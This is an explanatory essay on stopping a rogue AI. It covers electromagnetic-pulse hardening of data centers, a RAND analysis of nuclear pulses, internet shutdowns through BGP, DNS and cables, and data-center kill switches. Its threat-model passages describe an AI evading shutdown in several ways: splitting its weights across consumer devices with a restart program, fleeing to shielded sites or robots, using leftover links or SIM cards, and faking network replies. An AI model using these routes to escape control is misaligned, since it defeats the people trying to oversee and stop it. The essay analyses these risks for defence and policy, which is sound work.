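The military standard assumes that the site can supply its own power, which would take a lot of fuel at a large AI data center. A site that draws 100 megawatts would use 72,000 megawatt-hours in 30 days. If a generator produces about 4 kilowatt-hours per liter of diesel, the owner would have to store around 18 million liters. Pipeline gas avoids the storage and does not conduct a surge, but some pipelines depend on electric compressors that might fail with the grid.

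An owner could accept a shutdown and try only to keep the equipment intact. Backup power would then need to run only the controls, the communications and perhaps a small part of the computing until the grid returned. The National Coordinating Center for Communications recommends this kind of triage, with different protection levels for different systems. A pulse meant to stop an AI at such a site would succeed only temporarily, since the accelerators could restart once grid power returned.

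The generators can be a weak point. Owners commonly connect them to the grid supply through a switch that starts them automatically in a blackout. The long power line outside can carry a surge through this switch into the generators' electronics, so the center advises against a direct connection unless it has excellent surge protection. Its most thorough alternative uses grid power to run a motor outside the wall. The motor drives a generator inside through a nonmetallic shaft, so no metal crosses the barrier. A large AI site would need many of these motor-generator pairs.

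Cooling is harder to fit behind the shield. Nearly all the electricity that enters a data center becomes heat, which has to leave the building. The Department of Defense aims for fewer than 20 pipes and fewer than 10 ventilation openings through the barrier. Pipes follow the same cutoff rule as air vents, so a wide pipe needs either an array of narrow channels or an extra shielded space around it inside the barrier. The heat exchangers remain outdoors, along with any electronics mounted on them. If those electronics failed, the servers would soon have to shut down, even if the shield had protected them from the pulse.

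Data lines are easier to protect, because optical fiber can enter through a narrow metal tube. But equipment outside the wall that converts copper lines to fiber is likely to fail unless the owner hardens it too, so a site's servers could survive a pulse but have no connection to the outside.

Many companies rely on a second data center to take over if the first one fails. According to Interference Technology, backup sites are usually 60 miles away or less. That distance is enough to protect the backup from a fire or a burst pipe at the first site. But a weapon that explodes 400 kilometers up has a line of sight to points about 2,200 kilometers away in every direction, so both sites would be exposed. A backup on another continent would be safer, if the owner can tolerate the longer connection and the law allows the data to move.

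### Cost and current practice

Published estimates put hardening at a few percent of the cost of a new site, but they use different baselines. The National Coordinating Center for Communications expects Level 3 protection to cost far less than 1% of the cost of the whole system at many sites, and Level 4 from 1% to 5% if owners plan for it from the start. Michael Caruso, whose company ETS-Lindgren makes protective equipment, told a data center conference that protection would add about 5% to 8% to building costs, and that a retrofit could cost more.

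The two estimates may be close for an AI data center. If a site costs $10 billion, and the building with its power and cooling systems accounts for $4 billion of that, Caruso's range comes to $200 million to $320 million, or about 2% to 3% of the total. Neither estimate was specifically for AI, and cooling demands could raise the figure.

Few owners seem to have paid for this protection. Caruso said that data center designs had hardly addressed electromagnetic threats, and in 2025 Luzetsky still described progress across critical infrastructure as slow. The Uptime Institute advises data center operators, and its *Electromagnetic pulse and its threat to data centers* offers recommendations for assessing the risk, which costs much less than welding a steel shell.

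Owners also face more immediate threats than a pulse. In March 2026, drone strikes on Amazon Web Services data centers in the Middle East caused temporary outages, according to Bloomberg Government's *Data Centers Confront Rising Cyber and Physical Security Threats* (2026). Owners largely decide how to secure their buildings, and as of April the Trump administration had not indicated that it wanted new security requirements. Some owners were building their own electrical substations, but companies had rarely practiced moving their work to another site.

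### Keeping signals in

A metal shell weakens radio waves in both directions, so it also serves as a containment layer. The military already uses shielding to keep stray signals from revealing classified information. In an AI data center, the shell could prevent a system from reaching the outside world through an unauthorized radio link. Servers rarely need radios, but a technician may leave a phone inside, and malicious software can make a computer's own wiring emit weak signals.

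Shielding of 80 dB reduces radio power by a factor of 100 million. A 0.1-watt Wi-Fi transmitter would appear from outside to have a power of a billionth of a watt. An ordinary laptop outside probably could not connect to it, although a sensitive receiver near the wall might still detect the signal. At 30 dB, the apparent power is a tenth of a milliwatt, which could be enough for a laptop a few meters away to connect. Shielding that is adequate against a pulse may therefore be too weak for containment.

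Wi-Fi operates at 2.4 GHz and above, beyond the 1 GHz limit of the military requirement, and could pass through a 10-centimeter vent cell, which blocks only frequencies below 1.5 GHz. Containment therefore calls for the wider frequency range in the civilian guidelines. The National Coordinating Center for Communications notes that manufacturers typically make vents that work up to 18 GHz.

The shielding does not affect the fiber-optic cable. An AI system with internet access does not need a hidden radio, so the shell adds containment only where operators have already cut or tightly controlled the wired connections. The shell would also block a radio command to shut the system down. Anyone who wanted an emergency switch at a shielded site would have to run a cable to it or station someone inside.

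### Should governments require hardening?

The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, has published a short case for protecting data centers from electromagnetic pulses. In *Congress Should Stop Researching Data Center Threats and Start Protecting Them*, Tutor and Beaver (2025) argue that the economy and national security now depend on data centers, while each developer decides whether and how to protect them from pulses. Congress has told the General Services Administration, which manages federal property, to set minimum requirements for new data centers, covering power failures, break-ins, natural disasters and information security. Tutor and Beaver would add specific hardening standards for electromagnetic pulses and solar storms, and want Congress to consider paying for retrofits at existing sites.

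The best reason to mandate shielding is that a data center's owner does not bear all the losses from a failure. If the site goes down, hospitals and banks that depend on it may suffer far larger losses than the company that saved money on shielding. This is true whether or not the site runs advanced AI.

However, Tutor and Beaver overstate the threat by writing that either a pulse attack or a solar storm would wipe out all electronics in its path. They want to amend the Federal Data Center Enhancement Act, which concerns the government's own computing, so an amendment might do nothing for private projects such as Stargate, the $500 billion plan that opens their article. They also don't specify how much shielding Congress should require, and the cost would depend largely on whether it was 30 dB or 80 dB.

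The case against hardening comes from deterrence. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that countries have a reason to sabotage a rival's attempt to build superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks. The rival might lose control of the system and endanger everyone, or keep control and use it to dominate other countries. A government that expects sabotage therefore has a reason to hold back. The paper calls this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age.

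The standoff works only while each side can disable the other's project. Hendrycks and colleagues compare this to the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defenses so that both remained vulnerable to retaliation. They propose similar understandings not to fortify large data centers, because even a rumor of fortification could make a rival fear that time was running out.

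They also think fortification would fail. A data center deep underground would take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one, and the total cost could reach several hundred billion dollars. Cooling would be difficult, and adding ten times as many chips later would be prohibitively hard. Hackers and disloyal employees could still get in, and a rival could attack during construction.

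This argument is about burying data centers to protect them from missiles, and it applies only weakly to electromagnetic shielding. A few millimeters of steel would not stop a missile, hackers working through the network, or a disloyal employee. Hendrycks and colleagues describe escalation from spying to cyberattacks to physical strikes on data centers or their power plants. These steps don't include an electromagnetic pulse, so a shield would block a form of attack that their theory hardly relies on.

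Independent power is a more serious complication. Cutting the electricity to an AI project is an intermediate option for a rival, less drastic than bombing the data center. If the site could run for 30 days on its own generators, a rival might skip that option and choose something more violent. Rivals looking at satellite images might also be unable to tell a steel shell and large fuel tanks from the beginnings of a fortress.

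Concealment and dispersal threaten the deterrence theory more than shielding does. Hendrycks and colleagues reason that satellites could easily spot a giant computing compound in the desert. A government could instead hide its project among ordinary commercial data centers, of which the United States already has more than 5,000, or divide the work among many of them. Rivals would have to find the right buildings before they could threaten them, and might attack too widely if they guessed. Moving data between distant sites would slow the project down, and a very large project would still use conspicuous amounts of electricity. But Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that AI development may one day be less centralized. Shielding also helps concealment slightly, because it blocks stray radio signals that foreign intelligence services could intercept.

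Governments might try to harden only the data centers that essential services depend on and leave those that train the most advanced AI exposed. Hendrycks and colleagues already want rivals to distinguish destabilizing projects from consumer services, with inspections to confirm which is which. But an owner can move work from one data center to another, so a shielded building full of accelerators that serves hospitals this year could train a new model next year.

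A switch that only the home government controls would not reassure a foreign rival, since the rival could not use it. Hendrycks and colleagues briefly mention joint off-switches, which several governments would control together. A country with such a switch could shield its data centers against criminals and third parties while its main rival kept a way to shut the data centers down. Each side would need to trust that the other had not secretly disconnected the switch, and inspectors would have to check the wiring as regularly as engineers check the shield.

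## RAND's analysis of a nuclear pulse against a rogue AI

An off-switch works only at a data center that somebody has identified. In a paper RAND published in November 2025, Vermeer considers a worse case, in which a rogue AI has copied itself around the world, or soon will, and officials have concluded that it is an imminent danger to the public and to the survival of the US government. He examines three ways the United States might respond alone and at short notice: a nuclear pulse, a shutdown of the global internet, and specialized AI programs that would fight the rogue one.

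Vermeer wanted options with global reach, so he left out local measures, including cutting the power to data centers, and nontechnical ones, such as trying to deter or persuade the AI. After a quick look, he also set aside high-powered microwave weapons and physical strikes on power plants or computing sites because he thought they would be difficult to use globally. The paper therefore compares a few last resorts and leaves out many ordinary ways of stopping an AI. The AI it considers may also be able to act in the physical world and keep its machines running without human help.

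### Counting the bursts

The United States would explode nuclear warheads high above the ground and rely on E1, the fast part of the pulse, to damage the AI's hardware. Vermeer treats E3 mainly as a source of collateral damage, though he suggests later work might consider using it to cut off the AI's electricity.

His estimate of the number of warheads rests on *The Early-Time (E1) High-Altitude Electromagnetic Pulse (HEMP) and Its Impact* (Savage, Gilbert and Radasky, 2010), a study for Oak Ridge National Laboratory. A burst must generally be lower than 100 kilometers for the field on the ground to reach its peak, which planners put at 50,000 volts per meter. The pulse reaches everything on the ground within sight of the explosion, but most of that area receives a weak field. For a sample burst at 75 kilometers, Savage and colleagues calculated an average field of 10.4% of the maximum, or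 5,200 volts per meter if the maximum were 50,000.

From a height of 75 kilometers the horizon is about 970 kilometers away, so the pulse covers roughly 3 million square kilometers. Vermeer estimated from a figure in the 2010 study that fields above 75% of the peak cover only about 100,000 square kilometers, an area the size of South Korea. The rest is division:

contiguous United States: 8,000,000 km² ÷ 100,000 km² = 80 bursts

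a tenth of the Earth's land: 15,000,000 km² ÷ 100,000 km² = 150 bursts

Vermeer gives a range of 50 to 100 for the contiguous United States and presents the 150 as a hypothetical example. By the same arithmetic, covering all of Earth's land would take 1,500.

The division assumes, incorrectly, that the strong-field areas fit together without gaps or overlaps. The field is strongest near where the rays from the explosion cross the Earth's magnetic field at right angles, and weakest where the two run parallel. In the Northern Hemisphere this produces a curved band of strong field south of the point below the burst and a weak spot to the north. Engineers call maps of this pattern "smile diagrams". Complete coverage would require overlaps and therefore more warheads. However, Vermeer chose the 75% cutoff, and nobody has shown that electronics fail at that level. If weaker fields did enough damage,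 fewer warheads would be needed.

Larger weapons would not much reduce the number of warheads needed. A bigger explosion releases more gamma rays, which knock more electrons out of the air and strengthen the pulse. But those electrons collide with other molecules and free many slower electrons, which make the air conduct electricity. The weapon's X-rays can add to this conductivity. Conducting air weakens the field as it builds, so beyond a certain yield the extra gamma rays add little to the pulse. Savage and colleagues report that the maximum field on the ground does not correlate well with yield. EDTF (2019), the Electromagnetic Defense Task Force's review of EPRI's grid study, also rejects the idea that serious effects require megaton-class weapons. A planner could use smaller warheads, but would still need one for each area.

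Ionized air is also why the bursts would be spaced in time. The air stays conductive for a while after an explosion, which would weaken a second pulse formed in the same air. Vermeer says the necessary gap is unknown. Bursts over different continents probably would not interfere with each other, but neighboring ones could, and about 30 of the strong-field areas would fit within the area exposed to a single burst at 75 kilometers. During each pause, an AI that had lost contact with one region could switch off machines elsewhere or copy itself to a shielded site.

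### What would have to be true

Vermeer thinks a HEMP attack would be viable only if the pulse damaged enough hardware, the United States delivered enough weapons, the attack harmed the AI more than humanity, and other nuclear powers did not launch a massive counterattack.

The damage is very uncertain, and Vermeer thinks only an actual attack could settle the question. At 75% of the peak, the field outside a building is 37,500 volts per meter, and metal siding alone would reduce it to 3,750 inside. Many devices also have built-in protection against static electricity, which would reduce the effect of E1 by an amount that varies widely. Savage and colleagues consider E1 a serious threat to the grid, but they call the failure of every electronic device in the country an exaggerated scenario and doubt that more than a very small fraction of vehicles would suddenly stop. Radasky, one of the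 coauthors, has spent years warning about the pulse, so their doubts are fairly good evidence that much of the AI's hardware would survive.

The United States has thousands of nuclear warheads, so it could conceivably supply 150, but each would need a suitable design and a missile that could carry it to the right height and location. Vermeer assumes that enough would be available for a short list of targets, such as all the data centers in one country, while a global attack would probably take hundreds. In Vox's *How to kill a rogue AI* (January 2026), the journalist Joshua Keating pointed out that people must also still control the government and the military's command systems. An AI that threatened the survival of the US government might already have interfered with them.

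Loudoun County, Virginia, has a large concentration of data centers. If a burst were aimed there and its strong-field area were round, the area would be about 360 kilometers across, and Washington and Baltimore would be exposed to much the same field as the data centers. The servers would have some protection from the large buildings around them, but power lines in both cities would be in the open. The attack would therefore be most likely to damage the electricity and communications that people would need to fight the AI. Vermeer says this would be extremely counterproductive if the AI survived in shielded robots or recovered from backups.

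EPRI Journal reported that substation damage was unlikely to cause long, nationwide blackouts, which offers some reassurance about the harm to people. But a quick recovery would also restore power to the AI's data centers. EPRI's finding may not apply to an attack with dozens of weapons, because its study covered a single explosion and EDTF argues that several would amplify the effects.

Retaliation is perhaps the most serious objection. An American HEMP attack on other countries' infrastructure would look to their governments like a preemptive nuclear strike. Vermeer thinks that without communication and credible signals of intent, even partner countries might respond in kind. But HEMP is attractive mainly because the United States could use it quickly and without anyone's agreement. If the United States had time to convince Russia and China that the missiles were aimed at an AI, it would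 also have time to ask both countries to switch off their data centers. Detonating weapons only over American territory would be less provocative, but copies of the AI abroad would survive.

### Data centers, phones and robots

The first problem with using a pulse against data centers is that it may not do enough damage. There are enough warheads to target the large sites, but the buildings weaken the pulse and the processors inside may survive. The equipment outside is more exposed. Savage and colleagues mention that the Soviet tests of 1962 damaged diesel generators, which many data centers depend on when the grid fails. A pulse might therefore stop a data center for days or weeks but leave its processors intact, a result that a government could also get by cutting the power.

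No realistic number of warheads would reach every consumer device, because these devices are wherever people live. Gruetzemacher describes how an AI might exploit this by splitting its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and hiding the pieces on phones and computers. A small program would monitor the news and restart the AI when governments relaxed their emergency measures.

Suppose that the AI has divided its weights into 1,000 pieces and stored 100 copies of each, every copy on a different device, and that the pulses ruin 90% of all devices. If the devices fail independently, the chance of destroying every copy of one particular piece is:

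0.9¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.000027

After losing nine-tenths of its devices, the AI has about a 97% chance of still having at least one copy of each of the 1,000 pieces, and so a full set of weights. In practice, devices in the same city would tend to fail together, which improves the attacker's odds, but an AI that expected this could spread its copies across continents. Gruetzemacher acknowledges that running a model across such a network might take excessive computation and cause long delays.

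If the AI has shielded robots, a pulse can no longer be expected to harm it more than it harms people. A robot with a metal body and a battery has no long cable to pick up the pulse, although a designer would have to protect the openings at its joints and antennas. Vermeer and three RAND colleagues had already written about the combination of robots and advanced AI in *Averting a Robot Catastrophe* (2025). The robots would eventually need electricity and spare parts, so a long blackout might still stop them. But people would also run short of clean water and medicine, and could well be worse off before the robots stopped.

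Vermeer's HEMP analysis covers only hardware on the ground. Computers in orbit would largely escape the usual E1 pulse, which forms in the air below the explosion and travels mostly downward, but nuclear bursts can harm satellites in other ways. About 70% of the energy of a typical high-altitude explosion emerges as X-rays, according to Savage and colleagues, and little in space absorbs them before they reach a satellite. The X-rays can knock electrons out of the satellite's materials and create electromagnetic fields inside it. Electrons trapped in the Earth's magnetic field would do slower damage, as they did to Telstar in 1962. An AI in orbit would be at some risk, as would every country's communications and weather satellites, but it might have weeks to move elsewhere before the trapped electrons disabled its hardware.

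### Why power cuts come first

Vermeer prefers local power cuts wherever authorities can identify the target, and that preference is easy to defend. A cut would do less collateral damage than a nuclear pulse, carry far less risk of nuclear retaliation, and not depend on how much of a pulse the building blocks. Officials could also turn the power back on if they had picked the wrong site.

HEMP is therefore most practical against an AI running at a few known sites, where cutting the power is a better option. Cutting the power may be impossible if the AI has spread to millions of unknown machines, but a HEMP attack would then require far more weapons and may still miss some copies.

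Vermeer concludes that HEMP may not be a viable option, but still includes it in a layered strategy as a last resort. Few other measures would let one country produce a rapid and potentially permanent global effect. If everything else had failed and the alternative were human extinction, an attack with a small chance of success might be justified despite the terrible harm it would cause. He would reserve it especially for an AI with a robust physical presence. This is a little strange, because he also gives shielded robots as an example of what might survive the pulse.

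The layers could also interfere with each other. In Vermeer's example, authorities first release specialized AI programs and then restrict the internet to limit the rogue AI's spread. But those programs would use the internet to reach infected machines, and a later nuclear pulse might damage the computers they run on. Officials would have to decide, possibly with very little information, that one measure had failed before they disabled it with the next.

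### Using AI against AI

Vermeer describes two kinds of specialized program, both speculative. One kind, digital vermin, which he credits to his colleague Edward Geist, would copy itself onto as many computers as possible and use up the processing power the rogue AI needs. The vermin would need advanced hacking skills and the ability to modify themselves for each new environment. A built-in kill switch would help people remove them after the crisis, but Vermeer treats it as optional because the rogue AI might discover it and use it first.

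A hunter/killer AI would search infected computers for the rogue system and delete it. Its operators could give it whole data centers, a considerable advantage over a rogue AI that has to find computing power on machines it has broken into. A hunter that waits for human permission may lose to an opponent that doesn't, but one with the same independence might also escape control. Vermeer suspects that people may not be able to have a hunter that is both effective and under their control. Even so, he considers AI tools more likely to work than HEMP or an internet shutdown.

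Vox compares the idea to Australia's introduction of cane toads in the 1930s to control beetles. The toads did little to the beetles and became a lasting pest. Gruetzemacher would use the hunters later, after emergency measures had stopped the rogue AI from spreading, because hunting does not immediately cut off the power and networks the AI depends on. That order seems more sensible because the hunters would have more time, but authorities would still need a way to get them onto machines that had just been disconnected.

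### Reactions and later work

Vermeer concludes that existing technical tools may not stop an AI that has spread around the world, but that planning with other countries before a crisis could make better responses possible. He also concludes that the lack of a good remedy makes prevention more important. He told Vox that against a malevolent AI spread across the globe, "we have only bad options left to us." He considers an extinction-scale AI catastrophe improbable, but thinks loss of control is likely enough to prepare for.

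Nate Soares, coauthor of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, told Vox he was "heartened" to see parts of the national security establishment take up the problem. He broadly agreed with the conclusions but was even more skeptical about using AI to keep AI in check.

Gruetzemacher, one of the paper's two peer reviewers, gives HEMP a somewhat different role in his own 2026 framework, in which a nuclear pulse might force critical infrastructure to shut down if officials could not coordinate with the people who run it. The pulse would not have to destroy any processors, so the uncertainty about shielded servers matters less. But he expects a shutdown on this scale to affect billions of people by disrupting medical care, food and water. Neither he nor Vox recalculates the number of bursts, and Vox repeats the figure of 50 to 100. In September 2026, Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches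 before disaster strikes* reported that researchers still did not know whether people could stop a system designed to evade them.

RAND has also studied how officials might respond. A few weeks before the HEMP paper, it published *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025), which Vermeer coauthored. The paper reports on four runs of an exercise in which participants acted as a National Security Council committee during a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. They had to work out what the attack meant for national security and recommend a response to the president.

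More recent RAND papers emphasize resilience. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, argues that resilience and risk management should be core parts of national AI strategy. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), who both commented on Vermeer's paper before publication, argue in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* that the United States should prioritize avoiding strategic disaster on the way to artificial general intelligence (AGI). Their strategy includes making the AI ecosystem more resilient. If that came to mean hardened data centers with their own power, a nuclear pulse would be even less likely to stop an AI running in them.

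## Cutting an AI off from power and the internet

Cutting the power to an AI does far less harm than exploding nuclear weapons above it. Vermeer told USA Today that a kill switch for one building or data center "could be trivially easy", since someone could pull a plug, cut the power or block the internet connection. Stopping an AI that is running in many places is not trivial, because officials have to find and stop every copy or cut the connections between them.

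### At the data center

A data center's electrical system is designed to keep the servers running when the grid fails. Grid power normally reaches the servers through an uninterruptible power supply, a bank of batteries that takes over immediately in an outage. The batteries typically last for minutes, long enough for the generators to start and a transfer switch to move the building onto generator power. Some sites have two complete sets of this equipment, with each server connected to both, so the servers keep running if either set fails.

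If a utility disconnects the power line to stop an AI, batteries and generators take over as they would in any other outage and keep the AI running, for up to 30 days at a well-protected site. Sometimes a generator fails to start or a transfer switch sticks, and the servers shut down when the batteries run out, but a plan to stop an AI can't rely on such failures.

An emergency power-off is usually a button inside a server room, near the exit, meant for fires and electrical accidents. Pressing it cuts the grid supply and opens circuit breakers between the batteries and the servers, so backup power cannot reach them. The button may control only one room, so staff might have to press several to shut down a whole site.

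One accidental press of the shutoff button stops every server in the room, so owners often put a cover over it. They also have little reason to test it under load, because a realistic test would cause the outage the rest of the system is built to prevent. An untested button may have faults nobody knows about, such as failing to cut power to a rack that an electrician later wired to a different circuit.

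Vermeer worries more that the operator won't use the kill switch. Shutting off a data center stops all the work in it, not just the rogue AI, and the company then faces angry customers and possible legal claims. He told USA Today that it may not be rational for operators to use a kill switch unless they are liable for the damage from not using it. Several proposed laws would let governments order a shutdown, but Vermeer thinks a model's operator is better placed than an official to act quickly.

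Stopping one model may also fail to stop the agent that uses it. An AI agent consists of a model and a harness, the software that gives the model memory and instructions and passes its output to other programs. Thinh Nguyen, a law professor at the University of Florida, pointed out that a harness can be 20 or 30 lines of code, can run anywhere on the internet, and can switch to another company's model if it loses the first. He concluded that only shutting down the whole internet would guarantee that a kill switch works.

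An internet shutdown wouldn't guarantee that every AI agent stopped, because a harness on the same machine as its model doesn't need the internet. AI companies could also stop many agents by refusing their requests, provided that the companies recognized those requests, because a harness can do nothing without a model to call. An agent that used a downloadable model on its own hardware would escape this measure too.

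### Routes

If nobody knows where all the copies are, the remaining option is to cut the connections between them. Vermeer examines three ways to do this worldwide, which target the internet's routing, its naming system and its physical connections.

The internet is a collection of separately run networks, about 200,000 by Vermeer's figure. Each device on it has a numerical address. Networks use the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP) to announce to neighboring networks which blocks of addresses they can reach, and the neighbors pass these announcements on. If a network withdraws its announcement, other networks lose that path and look for another.

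A few very large networks, called backbone or Tier 1 providers, can reach the entire internet through agreements to exchange traffic with each other without charge. If all of them withdrew their routes at once, nearly the whole internet would become unreachable. They could also refuse new routes and ignore their neighbors' withdrawals, which would prolong the outage.

The US government would therefore need to control most of the backbone providers at the same time. No public list of them exists, and Vermeer thinks most are probably outside the United States. If the government compelled only the American providers, it might merely isolate the United States. Monitoring systems would detect a disruption this large and might automatically reverse it.

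BGPsec, a security extension that adds digital signatures to routing announcements, offers a possible shortcut. The signatures depend on certificates from five regional internet registries. Someone who controlled the right keys could revoke the backbone providers' certificates, and networks that check signatures would then reject those providers' routes. But few networks use BGPsec. In an unrepresentative survey from 2022, only 15% of participants in a routing-security program had reviewed or tested it.

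Even a successful attack on BGP would leave each network working internally, along with private links and some connections between smaller networks. Vermeer thinks a highly capable AI might easily set up new routes through systems it controlled. However, an AI can redirect traffic over existing fiber but can't create fiber where there is none.

### Names

The domain name system (DNS) translates domain names, such as a bank's, into numerical addresses. The 13 root servers at the top of the system direct queries to the servers for each ending, such as .com. Twelve organizations run the root servers, which have nearly 2,000 copies around the world. Nine of the organizations are based in the United States, and the other three are in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan.

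This is why Vermeer considers DNS an easier target than BGP. The US government would have to deal with 12 organizations, all in the United States or allied countries. It could shut the root servers down or have them give false answers. Little would happen at first, because other servers temporarily store recent answers. As those answers expired, more lookups would fail, and Vermeer expects most to fail after a day. Network administrators who kept their own copy of the root file could keep going longer.

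After a DNS shutdown, connections would still work for anyone who knew the numerical addresses. Few people know these addresses, but software can easily store them. An address in the older, still common format takes four bytes, so an AI could store a million of them in 4 megabytes, about the size of one photograph. The shutdown could therefore stop most people from using the web while a prepared AI continued to communicate.

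### Exchange points and cables

Cutting the physical connections would be harder for an AI to get around. Networks connect their equipment and pass traffic to each other in buildings called internet exchange points. More than 1,000 exchange points have at least two networks connected. Undersea cables reportedly carry over 99% of internet traffic between continents, and more than 600 are active or planned.

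Vermeer considers it physically impossible to disconnect everything in time. The work would take thousands of people at hundreds of sites in many countries. But internet traffic is concentrated in a few places, including São Paulo, Frankfurt, Amsterdam, London and northern Virginia. Disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchange points and certain groups of cables would probably disrupt a large majority of traffic. Satellites, connections within countries and the private cables of large technology companies would remain.

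Slower connections would hamper an AI's spread much more than its coordination. Suppose that a model's weights take up 1 terabyte, or 8,000 gigabits. The time needed to send them would be:

at 10 gigabits per second: 800 seconds, or about 13 minutes

at 10 megabits per second: 800,000 seconds, or about 9 days

A short text message would still take less than a thousandth of a second to transmit at the slower speed, not counting travel time. Existing copies could therefore keep coordinating over any remaining links, even if sending a new copy took more than a week. A physical cut is therefore most useful before the AI has spread widely, which is also when officials are least likely to agree that the danger justifies it.

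### When a backbone provider failed

On August 30, 2020, a mistake disabled CenturyLink, one of the world's largest backbone providers. Medina and Kesavan, in *CenturyLink / Level 3 Outage Analysis*, traced the failure to a customer's routine request to block traffic from one address. The rule that CenturyLink sent to its routers contained wildcards instead of that address, so it blocked BGP itself. Each router that applied the rule lost its BGP connections and, with them, the rule. It then reconnected, received the rule again and lost its connections again.

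CenturyLink also kept announcing routes that its customers had withdrawn, so traffic continued to flow into a network that discarded it. Vermeer cites this outage as an accidental example of how providers could prolong a shutdown.

The failure lasted nearly five hours, according to Medina and Kesavan. OpenTable, a restaurant booking service, lost much of its traffic throughout, while GoToMeeting, a video-meeting service, switched to a backup provider and had little trouble. The network company Cloudflare began rerouting traffic within seconds. In *August 30th 2020* (Prince, 2020), its chief executive reported that global traffic had fallen by 3.5%, and that nearly all of the drop occurred because CenturyLink's own internet customers in the United States were offline.

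This supports Vermeer's view that a government would need control of most backbone providers, since the internet kept working after losing one. It is weaker evidence about what would happen if all of them stopped, because Cloudflare sent its traffic through the others. The outage also shows how fast a shutdown could be once someone has control, since one faulty rule disabled a global network within minutes.

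Restoring the network took hours. *CenturyLink Outage Causing Internet Wide Problems* (Ullrich, 2020) reports that Prince suspects the engineers had trouble logging in to their own routers, and that CenturyLink warned customers they might have to reset connections by hand. Authorities planning to shut down a network and later restore it would need a separate way to reach the equipment. If they cut the internet before cutting power to the AI's data centers, they might also lose the remote controls for that power.

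### Iran's disconnection in 2026

Iran's internet shutdown in January 2026 was much closer than CenturyLink's mistake to the deliberate shutdown Vermeer describes, though it covered only one country. Iranian telecom operators depend on a state company for nearly all their international connections, and on January 8, during mass protests, that company cut the country off. Aceto, Persico and Pescapè (2026) found in *Iran's January 2026 Internet Shutdown* that even with such central control, traffic took more than two hours to fall to almost nothing. An AI that noticed the decline could have sent out a great deal of data in that time.

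The government initially cut Iran's domestic network and landlines too. Access began to return in late January, but the government imposed a second shutdown on February 28, when the United States and Israel attacked Iran. This shutdown lasted until May 26, or 88 days according to Filterwatch's *The Illusion of Reconnection* (2026). By day 37, the monitoring group NetBlocks was calling it the longest national shutdown on record (CP24, *Iran internet blackout is longest nationwide shutdown on record*, 2026). Traffic fell to well under 1% of its previous level, according to Cloudflare (2026).

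Iran's internet shutdowns left some systems connected. *A Multi-Perspective Study of the Internet Shutdown in Iran* (Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka, 2026) used internet-wide scans to count the Iranian machines visible from abroad. The count fell from about 935,000 before the shutdowns to between 10,000 and 11,000 in late March and early April. The machines still visible included parts of the mobile network, state infrastructure and the gateway itself. Some networks that appeared to be Iranian had never depended on the gateway. About 98% of the routes to ArvanCloud, an Iranian cloud company, ran through sites abroad, so the gateway could not block them. An AI with copies on such a network could have kept communicating with the rest of the world.

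The domestic network kept running during the second shutdown, and senior officials had SIM cards that still reached the global internet. Exceptions like these make a long shutdown bearable, but each is also a path an AI could use. An AI inside Iran could have spread through the domestic network for 88 days, and a single stolen SIM card might have connected it to copies of itself abroad.

Checking that a cut has worked may be harder than making it. Between 80% and 88% of Iran's address blocks remained in the global routing tables throughout the shutdown, because the gateway discarded traffic instead of withdrawing routes. Anyone who monitored only BGP routes would have missed the shutdown. After each restoration, scans seemed to find about 3.6 times as many machines as before. Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka showed that most of these did not exist, because a device at the gateway was replying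 for empty addresses. In an AI emergency, officials who relied on one kind of measurement could easily believe that they had isolated a country when they hadn't, particularly if the AI could fake the replies.

### What disconnection costs

Estimates of the cost to Iran vary widely. Afshin Kolahi, of Iran's Chamber of Commerce, put the direct losses at $30 million to $40 million a day. Shafaq News' *Iran restores internet access after months of restrictions* gives his total, including indirect losses, as nearly $80 million, and the number of internet users as 73.8 million:

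$80 million ÷ 73.8 million users ≈ $1.08 per user per day

Over 88 days that comes to about $7 billion. The Los Angeles Times' *Iranians are back online after a months-long shutdown* (2026) puts indirect losses at about twice the direct ones, which would raise the daily total to as much as $120 million. Dovhaniuk's *Internet restored in Iran, but with restrictions* gives a much lower figure of just over $6 million a day, which may cover only some businesses. War and a US blockade were damaging the economy at the same time, so any estimate of the shutdown's share is rough.

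The losses averaged a dollar a day but were very uneven. About 10 million Iranians have jobs that depend on the internet, and some people who made a living online lost all their income. At times, Tehran residents paid around $7.50 per gigabyte, roughly 100 times the normal price. Families could not reach relatives abroad. Activists also believe the government used the blackout to hide its violent crackdown on protesters. The economic estimates don't include that harm, which is a reason to be careful about who gets the power to disconnect a country.

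With around 6 billion internet users, a global shutdown at the same cost per person would cost about $6.5 billion a day. The true figure would probably be far higher, because richer economies depend more on the internet and most countries have no separate national network like the one Iran spent years building. Vermeer expects disruption to finance, traffic control, public safety and the industrial controls of essential services.

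Cutting power to a whole region is much more expensive. At Butt's figure of $7 billion to $10 billion, the August 2003 blackout cost $140 to $200 in about a day for each of the roughly 50 million people affected. Higher American incomes explain part of the gap with Iran, but a power cut also stops refrigerators, elevators and water pumps, and takes down the internet for anyone without backup power. If the AI's data center has its own generators, a regional blackout could hurt nearly everyone in the region while the AI keeps running.

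Cutting the power inside one known data center would cost much less than cutting it across a region, because only the data center's customers would be affected. Governments therefore have a good financial reason to invest in finding out where an AI is running, since narrowing a search from a region to a building may avoid billions of dollars in losses.

### Stopping is not removing

Vermeer writes that an attack on BGP would "contain, but not eradicate" a rogue AI, and he reaches the same conclusion about DNS and the exchange points. A disconnected copy can't spread to distant machines or coordinate with other copies over the internet, but it can keep running on its own computer. If that computer controls a factory or a laboratory, the copy may still be able to do harm there.

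Cutting a data center's power stops the copy of the AI running there but doesn't delete it. A model's weights are usually stored on disks or flash memory, which keep their contents without electricity. When the power returns, the data center's software may restart the AI automatically. A sudden cut also erases the computers' working memory, where investigators might have found evidence of what the AI was doing.

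Both measures give people time to remove the AI. At a known site, engineers could disconnect the storage before restoring power, examine it on isolated machines, and then erase or destroy it. They would also need to check the backups, which may contain the AI too. This is slow but feasible for one building. If the AI were on machines around the world, the people removing it would have to share instructions and lists of infected machines without the internet.

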